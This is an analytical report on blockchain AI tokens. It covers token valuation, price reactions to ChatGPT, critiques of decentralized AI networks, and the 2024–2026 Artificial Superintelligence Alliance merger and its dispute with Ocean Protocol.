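value of all tokens = annual sales ÷ number of times each token changes hands in a year

If customers buy $1 million of AI services a year and each token changes hands ten times in that year, the tokens need to be worth only $100,000 in total. A total value of $7.6 billion would require $76 billion of annual sales. Witt and colleagues put the value of all AI tokens at about $20 billion in April 2024, or 0.9% of the cryptocurrency market. If those tokens also changed hands ten times a year, that value would require $200 billion of annual sales.

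The formula assumes that customers have to pay in the token, that every token is available for payments, and that tokens keep changing hands at the same speed. Sales in dollars or by Visa don't require anyone to own the token. If holders lock up half the supply and the rest still changes hands ten times a year, $1 million of annual sales supports a total token value of $200,000. If no tokens are locked up, customers buy them just before paying, and providers sell them the same day, each token could be used for 365 payments a year, and the figure falls to about $2,700. Payment channels slow tokens down. If Maria fills a channel at the start of each month and Tomas claims his earnings at the end, each token can be used for only 12 payments a year.

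Defenders of high prices can reply that buyers are paying for future use. Suppose investors expect annual sales of $76 billion in ten years, which would make the tokens worth $7.6 billion then. If they want a return of 20% a year for the risk, they should pay $7.6 billion ÷ 1.2^10, or about $1.2 billion, today. If they see a one-in-ten chance of reaching those sales and expect the tokens to be worthless otherwise, they should pay about $120 million. A price of $7.6 billion today would make sense if they were sure of about $470 billion of annual sales in ten years. Issuing new tokens in the meantime would raise the sales needed to support each token's price.

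The reply could be right, but the token's price can't confirm it, because any price can be justified by some sales forecast. Checking it requires knowing whether sales are growing toward the forecast, and SingularityNET doesn't publish the necessary figures.

### AI tokens after the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It didn't run on SingularityNET or any similar network, and nobody needed an AI token to use it, so its release is a good test of how token prices respond to excitement about AI in general.

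Ante and Demir (2024), in *The ChatGPT effect on AI-themed cryptocurrencies*, found that ten AI tokens, including AGIX and FET, gained an average of 41.7% more than expected in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Nine of the ten beat their expected returns. Ante and Demir started with the 15 tokens that the price website CoinGecko classed as AI and dropped five that were rarely traded. They estimated each token's expected daily returns from how it had moved with Bitcoin over 100 days of earlier prices.

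This average covers only ten tokens and has a standard error of 13.5 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 68%. More than half of the gain came on a single day, nine days after the release. The comparison with Bitcoin also removed almost nothing, because a 1% change in Bitcoin had gone with only a 0.04% change in the tokens. Any general rise in small cryptocurrencies that fortnight would therefore have shown up as an effect of ChatGPT.

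Saggu and Ante (2023), in *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets*, used a better comparison. They gave extra weight to ordinary cryptocurrencies whose earlier price changes resembled those of the AI tokens, then measured how far the AI tokens diverged from them after ChatGPT's release. They tested a narrow group of 16 AI tokens and a broad group of 86, which included OCEAN.

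| Research | AI tokens | Period after release | Average gain beyond the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ante and Demir | 10 | Two weeks | 41.7% |
| Saggu and Ante | 16 | One month | 10.7% to 15.6% |
| Saggu and Ante | 16 | Two months | 35.5% to 41.3% |
| Saggu and Ante | 86 | Two months | 9.8% to 13.2% |

Mafrur cites both papers for gains of more than 41% within two weeks, but only Ante and Demir found that. The gain after one month may be smaller because part of the early rise faded, or because the papers used different tokens and comparisons. Lennart Ante worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

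Neither team counted how many AI services people bought, so increased use could have contributed to the gains. But Saggu and Ante found a simpler explanation in the public's interest in AI. After the release, but not before it, the narrow group's returns were higher on days when Google searches for "AI" or "ChatGPT" increased. News reports for professional investors had much less effect, and Saggu and Ante conclude that most of the demand came from ordinary members of the public. A Bloomberg headline they cite described a "stampede" into "faddish" AI tokens.

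*Testing for Herding in Artificial Intelligence–Themed Cryptocurrencies Following the Launch of ChatGPT* (Ballis and Anastasiou, 2023) used daily data from November 2022 to February 2023 and found that when the market fell, investors tended to imitate one another regardless of their own beliefs. Prices set this way are a poor guide to how useful a network will be.

*A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) gives a kinder interpretation, that investors had recognized the potential of AI. ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted to use AI, which could reasonably raise hopes for every AI business. But it was also a competitor, because someone who could get a translation from ChatGPT had less reason to open a wallet, buy tokens and pay Tomas.

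### Mafrur's review of AI tokens

Token prices alone can't show how well these networks work. In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, instead uses the projects' own documents and earlier research to compare ten tokens.

| Token | Project | What the project offers | Where the AI or computing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FET | Fetch.ai | Software agents | Mostly off-chain |
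| RNDR | Render | Rented graphics chips | Off-chain |
| TAO | Bittensor | AI models | Off-chain |
| OCEAN | Ocean Protocol | Data | Off-chain |
| AGIX | SingularityNET | AI services | Off-chain |
| CTXC | Cortex | AI models that smart contracts can call | On-chain |
| NMR | Numerai | Predictions for a hedge fund | Off-chain |
| IP | Story | Licenses for intellectual property | Mostly off-chain |
| DBC | DeepBrain Chain | Rented graphics chips | Off-chain |
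| ALI | Alethea AI | AI characters | Off-chain |

Only Cortex runs its AI models on a blockchain, and few people have adopted it. With the other tokens, the blockchain protects payments, but customers have to trust whoever runs the AI. Mafrur argues that many of the projects have copied an ordinary online AI service and added token payments and voting, which is the "illusion" in the review's subtitle. The finding accurately describes how the networks operated in early 2025, but the proof systems of 2026 have made it practical to check some off-chain answers.

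Mafrur also found quality control weak in token networks. A company can test its models internally and promise customers a certain standard of service, while token networks rely more on deposits and reputation, which work well only for some tasks. Numerai makes data scientists stake NMR on their predictions and takes tokens from those who do badly. This works because the stock market eventually shows who was right, but no similar event shows whether a translation or a piece of advice was good. Ocean Protocol lets people stake tokens on datasets they consider valuable, and Mafrur warns that early or organized buyers can manipulate the results. A network could have several providers answer the same question and pay them only if they agree, but the customer would then have to pay for several answers.

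The networks have few ways to filter out biased, offensive or malicious models. Alethea AI has tried moderation councils and votes on content, but Mafrur considers these experimental and hard to expand. The lack of filtering is partly deliberate, since blockchain projects value resistance to censorship.

Mafrur describes transactions as "modest" and SingularityNET's adoption as gradual but growing. The review gives no figures for either, so these are informed judgments, but its explanation for the limited use is persuasive. Developers wait for customers, who are themselves waiting for good services. Popular websites offer AI developers free models (Hugging Face) and free data (Kaggle), and people who only want a translation may not want to learn how to manage a crypto wallet.

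Mafrur expects blockchain AI services to cost more than ordinary ones in many cases. Allen and colleagues think small jobs are probably cheaper on networks of rented chips, but they expect slow connections between machines to be a serious problem for training the largest models. No systematic tests compare the costs, so neither view is certain.

Mafrur concludes that some of these projects risk being mainly speculative investments, and proposes many remedies. Some, such as proofs, sealed chips, and answers that several nodes agree on, would let customers check the AI. Others would make the networks faster or let people train a model together without sharing their private data. Mafrur also suggests putting experts alongside token voters, limiting large holders' rewards, and creating "red-team DAOs" that pay people to find dangerous failures.

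Another proposal is to reward people according to how much their data improves a model, using a method called Data Shapley. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test without any extra data, 70 with Maria's data, 60 with Tomas's, and 75 with both. Maria's data adds 20 points if it is added first and 15 if it is added second, for an average of 17.5. Tomas's adds 10 or 5, for an average of 7.5. Together they get credit for the full 25-point improvement. If the test measured how often a model refused dangerous requests, the same calculation would reward people whose data made the model safer.

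Some of the remedies would only help token holders. For example, Mafrur suggests that projects could use part of their revenue to destroy tokens. The resulting scarcity may raise the price, but it doesn't make an AI safer or more accurate. The red-team DAOs and expert advisers would do more for safety, though neither needs its own token.

### Criticism from inside the field

People who work on blockchains have made similar criticisms. In a survey of 11 decentralized markets for data and AI models, including SingularityNET's, Allen and colleagues found it unclear what decentralization changes apart from how customers pay. In many of these markets, the designers or the sellers set the prices, as in ordinary online markets. The researchers' group receives money from industry, and one of the survey's editors is also chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs.

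Xia and colleagues reviewed how blockchain projects reward AI agents. A good system would make honest, useful behavior the most profitable choice. They found that no deployed system fully achieves this and summed up the main obstacle as "Speculation dominates". An agent's owner may earn more from excitement about its token than from anything the agent does.

Mafrur adds that in many countries it is unclear how the law classifies these tokens or who is responsible for what a decentralized AI produces. This uncertainty may keep companies away, leaving speculators as a larger share of the buyers.

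### The case for token funding

Supporters of tokens can argue that speculation pays for research that companies wouldn't fund. Goertzel's approach to AGI has been out of fashion for most of his career, and the 2017 token sale raised $36 million for it without giving anyone shares. A venture capitalist might have told him to drop Hyperon and build a chatbot. Token holders who disagreed with him had no power to replace him, though they could sell their tokens.

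Witt and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, at about $4.6 million. SingularityNET's token sale raised almost eight times as much, although GPT-3's full cost also included salaries and earlier experiments. A lack of money therefore does not fully explain why SingularityNET fell behind the big companies.

A rising token price can keep such research going. The SingularityNET Foundation received 80 million tokens at launch, worth about $5.8 million at the sale price. If it had kept them all, a 40% rise would have added $2.3 million to its reserves even if it sold no AI services, while a 50% fall would have cost it $2.9 million. An organization that depends on this money may have to cut its safety work because market sentiment changes. Ordinary people seem to have driven demand after ChatGPT's release, so many of those taking the risk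 were probably not experts in AI or finance.

Freedom from shareholders lets researchers pursue unpopular ideas for decades, but it also makes it hard for the people who supplied the money to demand results or more spending on safety.

Defenders can point out that corporate AI also depends on speculation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that tend to rise with AI stocks to shares that don't. The AI-related shares did better around major releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though much of their advantage built up gradually between releases. Saggu and Ante report that shares in the media company BuzzFeed rose 120% in early 2023 after it announced it would use OpenAI's technology.

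Allen and colleagues add that AI companies have tried to protect their public goals with unusual forms of corporate governance but given in to pressure for profit from powerful partners, such as those who control computing power. This suggests that bad incentives aren't unique to token projects, but it doesn't show that tokens improve incentives. Stock investors can at least compare a company's share price with its audited sales, and they don't always react to a fashionable name. The 2024 review of ChatGPT research cites Pietrzak, who found little reaction when companies merely mentioned ChatGPT in official filings.

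The results of token funding are hard to judge so far. At SingularityNET, it has supported work on Hyperon, the reputation system and AI-DSL, none of which has yet produced anything close to AGI. Mafrur also names two projects that grew out of the network. Rejuve combines logical reasoning, neural networks and biological data from several species to study aging, and NuNet connects computers so that people can share processing power. Mafrur reports no treatment from Rejuve and no usage figures for NuNet. The lack of a breakthrough gives outsiders little reason to believe that tokens finance better research than grants or companies do, but it doesn't prove that the money was wasted, because basic research can take decades to produce results.

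The best argument for tokens may be that they can help a project keep its promises. Allen and colleagues discuss economic research on platforms that hand some decisions to fixed rules. A company can promise to show few advertisements and then change its mind when profits fall. The promise is more believable if users control the decision and can verify it. SingularityNET could similarly write a smart contract that sends 5% of every payment to independent safety testers. If annual sales were $1 million, the testers would receive $50,000, whatever the price of the token. The founders couldn't quietly cut that budget.

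## The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance from merger to dispute

Ocean Protocol had set aside about half of its tokens for its community, but it kept them in a shared wallet instead of a contract with fixed spending rules. In July 2025 the people who controlled the wallet converted most of these tokens into FET, and nearly all of the FET had gone to an exchange or to private trading firms by mid-October. This led to a dispute between Ocean and the two projects it had joined the year before in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance.

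### The announcement of March 2024

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol announced the alliance on March 27, 2024. They planned to replace their three tokens with one called ASI, short for artificial superintelligence. The organizations would stay separate, each with its own leaders, staff and token reserves. A council of four would govern the alliance, with Fetch.ai's founder, Humayun Sheikh, as chairman and Goertzel as chief executive. The other two seats went to Ocean's co-founders, Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy.

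In *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), Fetch.ai argued that superintelligence would bring benefits too great for a few to control. It wanted to offer an alternative to companies that could lock customers in, bias their AI or remove users from their platforms. The alliance also planned to use its combined size to secure chips and energy.

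The three projects gave similar reasons in a joint press release published by ITWeb Africa, *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). Goertzel said no "particular party with their own biased interests" should own or control AGI. Sheikh promised "ethical and transparent AI", and Pon described the token as a way to secure the network, open up data and pay for computing without banks.

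These are arguments against monopoly and misuse, but neither text explains how a shared token would make an AI less likely to pursue harmful goals of its own. Merging the tokens doesn't necessarily spread control either, because a rich buyer who would have needed large holdings of three tokens now needs a large holding of only one.

The alliance also committed its members to very little. *Three-Body Problem* (2024), by the law firm Mayer Brown, compared it to a joint venture, in which separate businesses set up a new body together. The paper found few binding obligations and no assurance that the three members would ever collaborate meaningfully on products. Fetch.ai presented this looseness as freedom, promising that each foundation could do as it liked and that community members could leave at any time.

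### What holders received

The merger used FET as its base. One FET would become one ASI, one AGIX 0.433350 ASI, and one OCEAN 0.433226 ASI. Fetch.ai calculated the rates from a snapshot on March 25, so 1,000 AGIX would become 433.35 ASI of roughly the same value.

Fetch.ai planned to create 867 million new tokens for AGIX holders and 611 million for OCEAN holders, which would bring the total to about 2.63 billion. If everyone converted, the original FET holders would have about 44% of the supply, AGIX holders 33% and OCEAN holders 23%.

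The press release put the combined value at $7.6 billion on March 26. This is a "fully diluted" value, the market price multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist. It implies a price of about $2.89 per FET. The conversion brought in no new money, so the alliance did not have $7.6 billion to spend on AI.

Holders of AGIX and OCEAN could convert their tokens at any time. Fetch.ai told them that the rate was fixed, that there was no deadline, and that they could wait ten years.

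The fixed rate also linked the tokens' prices. If FET trades at $2 and OCEAN at 80 cents, a trader can buy 1,000 OCEAN for $800, convert them into 433 FET and sell those for $866. Traders who do this push up the price of OCEAN until the profit disappears. The link holds only while the bridge, the software that converts the tokens, stays open.

### Votes, delays and a name that didn't stick

Fetch.ai promised in its announcement that all three projects would put the merger to their communities. But according to Mayer Brown, Ocean approved it without a token-holder vote. Fetch.ai held three votes, one on merging the token and one on each partner, and SingularityNET needed a supermajority.

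Voting opened on April 2, and on April 16 the alliance announced the merger's approval in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024). Pon said he was glad that "the Fetch and SingularityNET communities" had approved it. The announcement included no turnout figures.

The projects intended to rename FET on June 11 and merge the tokens two days later. On June 11, they instead postponed the merger to July 15. In *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Announces Revised Timeline for Token Merger* (2024), they explained that exchanges and validators (the operators who check and add blocks) needed more time. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance later published a guide to a two-phase merger starting on July 1. Cudos, which supplies computing power, joined in September after another vote.

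The name ASI never fully replaced FET. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that Fetch.ai renamed the existing token instead of launching a new smart contract. Most exchanges and price websites continued to list the token as FET.

### What the council controlled

The rules proposed in 2024 required approval from two thirds of the council and a majority of the token holders' votes before the alliance could admit a project, create more tokens or change the council's constitution. Each of the three foundations then had to ratify the decision.

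A two-thirds majority on a four-member council requires three votes, so Ocean's two founders could have blocked any of these changes by voting together. SingularityNET's later governance review describes a council with two people from each organization. On a council of six, the other four could outvote Ocean's two, though Ocean's foundation could still refuse to ratify.

These rules restrained the alliance as a whole but left each member free to manage its own reserves. Token holders had little legal protection if a member mismanaged its reserves. Mayer Brown pointed out that council members, unlike directors of an ordinary company, had no legal (fiduciary) duty to act in token holders' interests. It was also unclear how each foundation would identify its own voters once everyone held the same token.

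### Ocean leaves

On October 9, 2025, the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors from the alliance and resigned as a member with immediate effect. It told its community that it had secured independent funding. It also planned to use part of the profits from businesses built on its technology to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens. According to The Block, Ocean's work with its partners over the previous year had included technology integration, podcasts and events.

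Hayes, in *Beyond the Token Merger*, gives a less friendly version of Ocean's reasons. In this account, Fetch.ai pressed Ocean to convert all its treasury tokens into FET, and Ocean refused because the treasury belonged to a separate body, oceanDAO. Ocean also called the alliance's governance "administratively heavy, slow", and more focused on show than on products. The article appears to be machine-written, so its paraphrases need some caution. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this account.

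The first public replies were mild. The alliance wrote that "transitions are natural", and FET fell by only about 3.8% after the news.

Ocean reported that holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN since July 2024, leaving roughly 270 million tokens at 37,334 addresses. However, 661 million of the roughly 1.14 billion converted tokens came from the community wallet, so the 81% figure may overstate how broadly holders supported the merger. Outside that wallet, holders converted about 64% of their tokens.

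### Following 286 million FET

CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* gives exact figures for the wallet's conversion, taken from a lawsuit that Fetch.ai later filed. The wallet exchanged 661,218,319 OCEAN for 286,456,967.46 FET. At the official rate,

661,218,319 × 0.433226 = 286,456,967.47

The two results differ by a hundredth of a token, so the wallet received what any OCEAN holder was due under the merger terms. It now held almost 11% of the planned supply of FET, which would be a majority in a vote with 20% turnout.

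Bubblemaps, a firm that traces transfers on public ledgers, followed the FET from there, and *What Caused the Fetch.ai-Ocean Protocol Dispute?* (Tsentsura, 2025) describes the route. In July, 90 million FET went to GSR Markets, which arranges large trades privately to avoid moving the price on public exchanges. On August 31, the remaining 196 million went to 30 new wallets. By mid-October, about 160 million FET had reached the exchange Binance and 109 million had reached GSR.

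Tsentsura's article dates these transfers to 2024, a year too early. The lawsuit and Ocean's account, which its former partners cite, date the conversion to the start of July 2025.

Projects often send tokens to an exchange or a trading firm to sell them, but they may also lend them to traders who keep a market running, or simply hold them there. Once tokens enter Binance, the company records trades privately, and the blockchain no longer shows who owns them. Bubblemaps therefore said it could not confirm that Ocean had sold the FET. However, a summary on the case page of Bubblemaps (2025) presents a sale of more than $100 million as a fact.

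News reports valued the tokens very differently, mostly because they used different dates and amounts. Unchained gives the two most common figures, $191 million and $120 million.

| Value | What it covers | Implied price of one FET |
|---|---|---|
| $191 million | All 286 million FET when the wallet converted them | 67 cents |
| $120 million | Nearly 270 million FET sent to Binance or private trading firms by October 14 | 44 cents |
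| $70 million | The same 270 million FET at the price on October 21 | 26 cents |
| $22.4 million | Money raised, according to Ocean | Unknown |

The third value is calculated from a transfer of 16.05 million FET that day, worth $4.19 million. The $120 million figure probably uses the prices at which the tokens moved over several months.

Price changes can't easily explain the last figure. If Ocean's side had sold 263 million FET, as the lawsuit alleges, and received only $22.4 million, it would have got less than 9 cents each, a third of the lowest price in the table. Either it sold far fewer tokens, it sold them at a huge discount, or the $22.4 million leaves out some of the proceeds. The ledger can't show which of these is true, though bank and exchange records could.

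### How long it took anyone to object

The conversion was publicly visible from July 1, but the public accusations began only after Ocean's exit. On October 15, Sheikh posted an account of the transfers and wrote that if a stand-alone project had done this, "it would be classed as a rug pull", crypto slang for developers taking investors' money and disappearing. Sheikh labeled this a personal opinion.

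For three and a half months, a tenth of the alliance's main token moved through a public ledger and neither partner objected publicly, though they may have asked Ocean about it privately. Public records of an AI's behavior would be no more useful if nobody watched them, and most would be harder to read than a list of payments.

On October 21 Sheikh offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the signers of oceanDAO's wallet and their connections to the Ocean Protocol Foundation. The wallet held Ocean's largest fund and was a "multisig", meaning it released tokens only when a set number of keyholders signed. Anyone could look up the keyholders' addresses, but not their names. Sheikh sought the names this way even though he had sat on a council with two of Ocean's founders.

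### Who was entitled to the tokens

In the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, Ocean's former partners give the history behind their complaint. In May 2023 Ocean created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the total supply, and put them in a multisig wallet "for community incentives". It sent another 77.8 million to oceanDAO's wallet and then gave up ownership of the token contract. Under the Vision Paper, a joint plan that all three partners agreed to in April 2024, about 700 million OCEAN were meant for community incentives and would keep that purpose after the merger.

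In June 2025 oceanDAO set up Ocean Expeditions, a body in the Cayman Islands, and transferred its assets to it. Pon became the sole director. The wallet's OCEAN was converted days later.

The partners asked which votes oceanDAO had held since it stopped giving out grants, who had chosen the keyholders, and whether the community had approved the conversion or any later sale. They also asked who ultimately owned Ocean Expeditions and proposed an independent review. Sheikh said in a post quoted by Yellow that the tokens had been "taken unethically and unlawfully".

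Ocean called the accusations "false, misleading, and libelous". *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (Okoth, 2025) reports Ocean's argument that neither oceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions had signed the merger agreement. Ocean said the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, which held them for the Ocean community and owed the alliance nothing. Pon also defended splitting the treasury among 30 wallets in the first of a series of published replies to Sheikh.

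Even if Ocean is right that the alliance had no claim to the tokens, it could still have wronged its own community. A contract claim against Ocean Expeditions is harder to make if it never signed the agreement. But the tokens' stated purpose dates from 2023, before the alliance existed, and independence from Fetch.ai doesn't show that the keyholders were spending the tokens on that purpose. A recorded vote by OCEAN holders or a list of the programs that received the money would be good evidence that they were.

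Some of the confusion comes from what Ocean gave up in 2023. The Ocean Protocol foundation states in *The Ocean Token* that it "renounced all control" over the OCEAN contract. That prevents it from using the contract's special powers, such as creating more tokens. It doesn't restrict the few signers whose keys control a wallet that already holds 719 million tokens, half the supply.

The ledger accepted every transfer because the signatures were valid. It could not check whether the signers were acting for the community, and nothing recorded on it settles who was entitled to the FET. The partners relied on a sentence in the Vision Paper, but they could have prevented the rapid transfers by insisting on a smart contract before merging. For example, the contract could have released the 286 million FET in 60 equal monthly amounts of about 4.8 million and let OCEAN holders vote to stop the payments.

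### The closed bridge

Ocean claimed in turn that the merger agreement required Fetch.ai to put another 110.9 million FET into the bridge for OCEAN holders, and that Fetch.ai had not done so.

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD* reports that the board suspended the bridge in response to Ocean's exit. The board's preliminary view was that Ocean had broken its contractual obligations to Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, partly by encouraging exchanges to list OCEAN independently again. The board was also seeking legal advice on whether the ASI community could decide what to do with 110 million FET that had not yet gone into the bridge, with one option being to burn (permanently destroy) them.

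About 268 million OCEAN remained outside the merger. At the fixed rate they were worth 116 million FET, or about $30 million at 26 cents per FET. Many of the owners had presumably just assumed they could convert at any time. The suspension came 15 months into an offer that Fetch.ai had described as indefinite.

A vote would have been a poor way to decide fairly whether to burn the tokens. FET holders stood to gain from a smaller supply, while OCEAN holders stood to lose the tokens needed to honor their conversions. If only FET holders could vote, OCEAN holders would have had no say, even though they had the most to lose.

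The board may have had good reasons to pause the bridge, since it was unsure what Ocean intended. But the bridge was supposed to run on fixed terms, and a few directors could stop it. Ocean's keyholders and the alliance's board each had more power than the public promises implied.

### Why FET fell by 93%

FET reached a record of $3.47 on March 28, 2024, the day after the merger announcement. By late October 2025 it traded at about 26 cents, roughly 93% lower. OCEAN fell 87% from its peak, according to Okoth.

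| Date | Price of FET | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2024 | About $2.89 | Valuation for the merger |
| March 28, 2024 | $3.47 | Record high |
| July 1, 2025 | About 67 cents | Conversion of the community wallet |
| October 21, 2025 | About 26 cents | Sheikh's offer of a reward |

Fetch.ai and its fellow plaintiffs blame Ocean for pushing the price down, first by selling and then by leaving. Tsentsura finds some support for a project-specific cause, because FET fell further than comparable AI tokens. Render lost about 63% over the same period and Bittensor's token about 50%. Tsentsura also points to a steep decline that began on July 22, 2024, three weeks after the supposed date of the conversion.

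That last argument fails once the date is corrected. The decline began almost a year before the wallet converted its OCEAN, so these sales can't have caused it. By July 1, 2025, before the conversion, FET had already lost 81% of its peak value, or $2.80 of its total $3.21 fall.

The sales could have contributed to the later drop from 67 cents to 26. Transfers worth $120 million over 105 days average about $1.1 million a day. Tsentsura gives FET's usual daily trading as $100 million to $300 million, and if that was still true in 2025, the transfers were only about 1% of it. But much of that trading is the same tokens changing hands repeatedly, so a steady seller who never buys back can affect the price more than the percentage suggests. Fear of further sales could also have driven people away.

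A general market decline better explains the larger, earlier fall. Tsentsura notes that most smaller cryptocurrencies fell 50% to 80% from their peaks. FET also fell from an unusually high price, reached while traders were excited about the merger. Its extra losses may reflect disappointment with the alliance, but nobody has separated that from the other causes.

### Settlement talks and the lawsuit

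In late October 2025, both sides considered a deal mediated by GeoStaking, a company that runs a validator on Fetch.ai's network. On October 24, Sheikh offered to drop every legal claim if Ocean returned the tokens, and to pay the legal costs of returning them. GeoStaking reported that Ocean was willing but wanted a written proposal first. Cointelegraph misreported the conditional offer as a settlement the same day, posting that Ocean "will return" about $120 million in FET.

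Returning the tokens might have been difficult. If Ocean's side had sold 263 million FET, buying them back at 26 cents each would have cost about $68 million, three times what it said it had raised. Buying a tenth of the supply would also have driven up the price.

Eleven days later, Fetch.ai's affiliate Fetch Compute and three token holders filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York. They sued the Ocean Protocol Foundation, Ocean Expeditions, oceanDAO and the co-founders Pon, McConaghy and Christina Pon. The claims include fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. The plaintiffs want damages, the reversal of transactions and the surrender of any profits. According to CryptoSlate, they mainly argue that Ocean called oceanDAO autonomous while a small group could move its assets without the holders' approval.

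Ocean's lawyer, Preston Byrne, called it "a very strange lawsuit" that seemed designed for social media. Ocean had also said that the dispute was already in arbitration and that Sheikh had refused its offer to make the adjudicator's findings public. CryptoSlate does not name SingularityNET among the plaintiffs. Goertzel said he was "very unpleasantly surprised" by some of Ocean's actions but would leave the legal side to the lawyers.

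In February 2026 the founders asked the court to dismiss the case before it considered whether the tokens had been misused. According to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, they argued that a court in Manhattan has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany, or over a decentralized organization. Law360's coverage ends with that request and mentions no ruling or settlement.

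If the founders win on jurisdiction, the plaintiffs may have to start again in another country. Someone harmed by an AI on a decentralized network could face the same difficulty, because the network's operators might live in a dozen countries and its governing body might have no address. The jurisdiction argument doesn't always work, because American courts have treated some DAOs as associations of identifiable people who can be sued.

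### The alliance without Ocean

The alliance still includes Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Cudos, and work on ASI:Chain has continued since Ocean left. The OCEAN token trades separately again on exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken.

Hayes reports that 91 validators and about 25,000 people who delegate tokens to them had staked 557 million FET, about a fifth of the supply planned in 2024. Use of the network's AI is harder to judge. Fetch.ai has advertised between 2.7 million and 3 million software agents, but when the researchers Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha examined its agent platform in early 2026, they found just over 36,000 active in the registry that agents use to find one another. The larger number apparently includes agents merely listed on the marketplace. Dey and Viradecha also identified 62 missing capabilities, including some in security and observability.
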